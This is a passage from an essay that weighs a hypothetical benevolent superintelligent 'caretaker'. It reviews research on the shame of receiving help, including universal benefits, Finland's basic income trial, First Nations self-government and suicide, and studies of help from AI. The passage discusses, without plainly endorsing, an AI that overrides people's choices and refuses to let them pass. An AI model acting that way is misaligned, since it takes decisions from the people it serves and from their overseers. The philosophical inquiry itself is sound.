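The form and source of help can add to the shame. Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki, in *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, compare gifts of money with gifts of food and urge charities to find ways to remove the shame of accepting their money. *Ethical issues in donation-based prosocial interventions for health*, a literature review, warns that charity may harm recipients' self-esteem, particularly when the donor has a much higher social status. It adds that gratitude may raise self-esteem.

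In a 2018 laboratory experiment, Jana Friedrichsen, Tobias König and Renke Schmacker offered subjects a payment that would leave them better off, and varied what accepting it would reveal about them. Some subjects refused when accepting would mark them as low in ability, and some refused when it would mark them as willing to live at other people's expense. This suggests that people are ashamed of being seen in either way. If everyone received the same payment, accepting it would reveal neither trait.

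One of the main arguments for universal benefits over means-tested ones is that they are less embarrassing to accept. Evidence from school meals partly supports this. When New York middle schools made lunch free for everyone, pupils who were already entitled to free lunches ate more of them. Embarrassment may have kept them away before, but so may the forms their parents had to fill in.

Supporters of universal payments often cite Finland's basic income trial. In 2017 and 2018 the Finnish social insurance agency paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people 560 euros a month, whether or not they looked for work or found it. Near the end of the trial, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in a comparison group, and had more confidence in their future. But only 31 per cent of the recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group answered the survey, and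 nobody had asked them these questions before the trial. The payment was also unconditional but not universal, since all the recipients were unemployed when they were chosen. Some of their confidence may have come from being able to take a job without losing the money.

In these studies, people mostly feel ashamed in front of those who don't need the help, such as taxpayers, officials and richer neighbours. Under the caretaker, everybody would receive help, no taxpayer would pay for it and no official would look down on recipients. Nearly all of that shame would probably disappear, which counts in the caretaker's favour. We can't learn from research on poverty whether people would feel ashamed in front of the caretaker itself.

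### Self-government in British Columbia

Experiments with individuals can't show what happens when outsiders manage the affairs of a whole people, but a 1998 study by the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde comes closer. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* compares youth suicide across the First Nations communities of British Columbia, known as bands. They argue that people care about their own futures partly because they see themselves as continuing through time, and that those who lose that sense because their culture has been broken up around them are at greater risk of suicide.

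A later chapter, Chandler and Lalonde's *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, summarises the original data and adds to them. Between 1987 and 1992, the youth suicide rate among First Nations people in the province was more than five times the national average. But more than half of the nearly 200 bands had no youth suicides, and over 90 per cent of the deaths were in fewer than a tenth of the bands. Chandler and Lalonde checked each band for six markers of cultural continuity, including self-government, legal claims to its land, and control over its schools, health care and police. No band with all six had a youth suicide in those years, and the rate in bands with none was more than ten times the national average.

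Data for 1993 to 2000 showed a similar pattern, with two more markers: women holding most of the seats on the band's council, and local control of child services. Poverty didn't explain the differences. A combined measure of how well off the bands were had a correlation of 0.11 with suicide, which was not statistically significant. Remoteness made no significant difference either.

The numbers are less reliable than they look, mainly because many bands are tiny. Suppose every band had 100 young people, all with the same risk of 60 suicides a year per 100,000. About 70 per cent of the bands would still have no suicides in six years, while a single suicide in that time would give a band an annual rate of 167 per 100,000. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledge that some communities may simply have been lucky so far. Luck is a poorer explanation of their second set of data, in which broadly the same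 communities did well or badly as before.

It is also hard to say what self-government contributes by itself. It never occurred without some of the other markers, and only two self-governing bands had fewer than five of them. Trusted leaders and few family crises could also explain the link, since they help a community both win control of its schools and keep its young people safe.

Later evidence is mixed. In 2007 Darcy Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde found very few youth suicides in bands where at least half the members could hold a conversation in their own language. That supports the theory about culture, but a people can keep its language without governing itself. In Nunavut, a territory that Canada created in 1999 and where a large majority of voters are Inuit, suicide has remained many times more common than in the country as a whole. One might answer that a territorial government is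 very different from local control and couldn't quickly undo the damage of earlier decades.

The history behind these figures matters as much to the caretaker case as the figures themselves. Governments had taken First Nations land and removed many children from their families, so the bands were recovering from a guardian that had harmed them, which the caretaker has not done. If self-government does protect lives, a welfarist has a strong reason to want it, and a benevolent caretaker would have the same reason to grant it. For the objection to succeed, people must have a complaint even where self-government saves no lives.

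### Help from a machine

Research on help from AI is closer to the caretaker case in one respect, because the helper isn't human. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, and the worker either asked for help or was offered it unprompted. The workers then rated their agreement with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". The table gives the average scores, where higher numbers mean a greater threat to the worker's self-image.

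| Helper | The worker asked | The helper offered unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

When workers asked for help, help from AI threatened them more than help from a colleague did. When they hadn't asked, the source of the help made no significant difference. Harari and Amir suggest that people feel comfortable asking colleagues because they can return the favour, which they can't do for ChatGPT. People couldn't return a superintelligence's favours either.

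A second experiment, with 571 workers, compared an AI that asked whether it should go ahead with one that had already drafted the slides. Workers found both more threatening than an AI that waited for a request, and asking permission didn't significantly reduce the threat. The workers only imagined the scene, and the average threat was low in every condition, but the result suggests that a caretaker may not spare people's feelings by offering help instead of imposing it. An offer still leaves the decision with them, which matters for their authority even if it doesn't make them feel better.

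The helper's ability matters too. In *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents*, Adam, Diebel and Goutier (2023) studied AI help given to 199 software developers on tasks central to their professional identity. Unrequested help threatened them only if the AI was more competent than they were. This is probably the least comforting result for defenders of a superintelligent caretaker, which would be more competent than everyone at nearly everything. But much of a caretaker's work would be tasks like interpreting people's blood tests, and few people's sense of who they are depends on doing such tasks themselves.

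Machines may also weaken people's attachment to their own aims. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of goals that an AI had written for them and felt less committed to pursuing them. The loss of ownership was about 55 per cent larger among people with little general confidence in their abilities, who are also the most likely to want such help. Goals written by a friend might reduce ownership just as much, so the result may have more to do with delegation than with AI.

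The evidence on friendly conversation is thinner. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* reports slightly lower self-esteem after chatting with an AI than after writing in a journal (2.63 versus 2.72). The study had about fifty participants, and its data supported a difference only slightly better than no difference.

But many people find a machine easier to face when they are upset or embarrassed. MIT Sloan describes an experiment in which 965 people imagined having a financial problem such as credit card debt. Most preferred to discuss it with a human adviser, unless the cause was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Roddel (2025) reports that shoppers buying diarrhoea medicine would rather deal with a chatbot than a person.

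Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, test the explanation that people are less afraid of being judged when an AI comforts them. In one experiment, 600 American workers listened to a recording of a supervisor being rude to them, wrote about how it felt, and then all heard the same supportive message. Half believed it came from a coworker and half from an AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who thought an AI had comforted them scored 3.00 for fear of being judged, compared with 3.45 for the others, and they were also less anxious. A second experiment, with 1,099 people, found that AI had the same advantage over a stranger on a support hotline. In a third, 448 people described a bad encounter of their own to a real person or a real AI, and again the AI made them less afraid of being judged.

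Some of the embarrassment about using AI comes from worrying about what other people will think. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* describes a study in which 497 people imagined using AI at work and expected their managers and coworkers to think them lazier and less competent for it. If everybody had the same caretaker, nobody would stand out for using it, so this worry would presumably fade, just as the shame of taking benefits would if everyone received them.

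The comfort people take in a machine's support may not last, because it depends on what they believe about machines. Raveendhran and Foulk also asked 199 people how capable they expected humans and AI systems to be of judging others negatively. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 6.20 for humans and 3.76 for AI. People relax in front of a helper that they think has no opinion of them, but the caretaker does have opinions of people and acts on them when it overrides their choices. A ward who understood this might feel much as she would in front of a human expert who never forgot anything. Raveendhran and Foulk warn that people's expectations of AI may change with experience. They also measured feelings only straight after a short exchange about a minor upset, so their results are weak evidence about a lifetime with a helper that could also refuse to let someone past.
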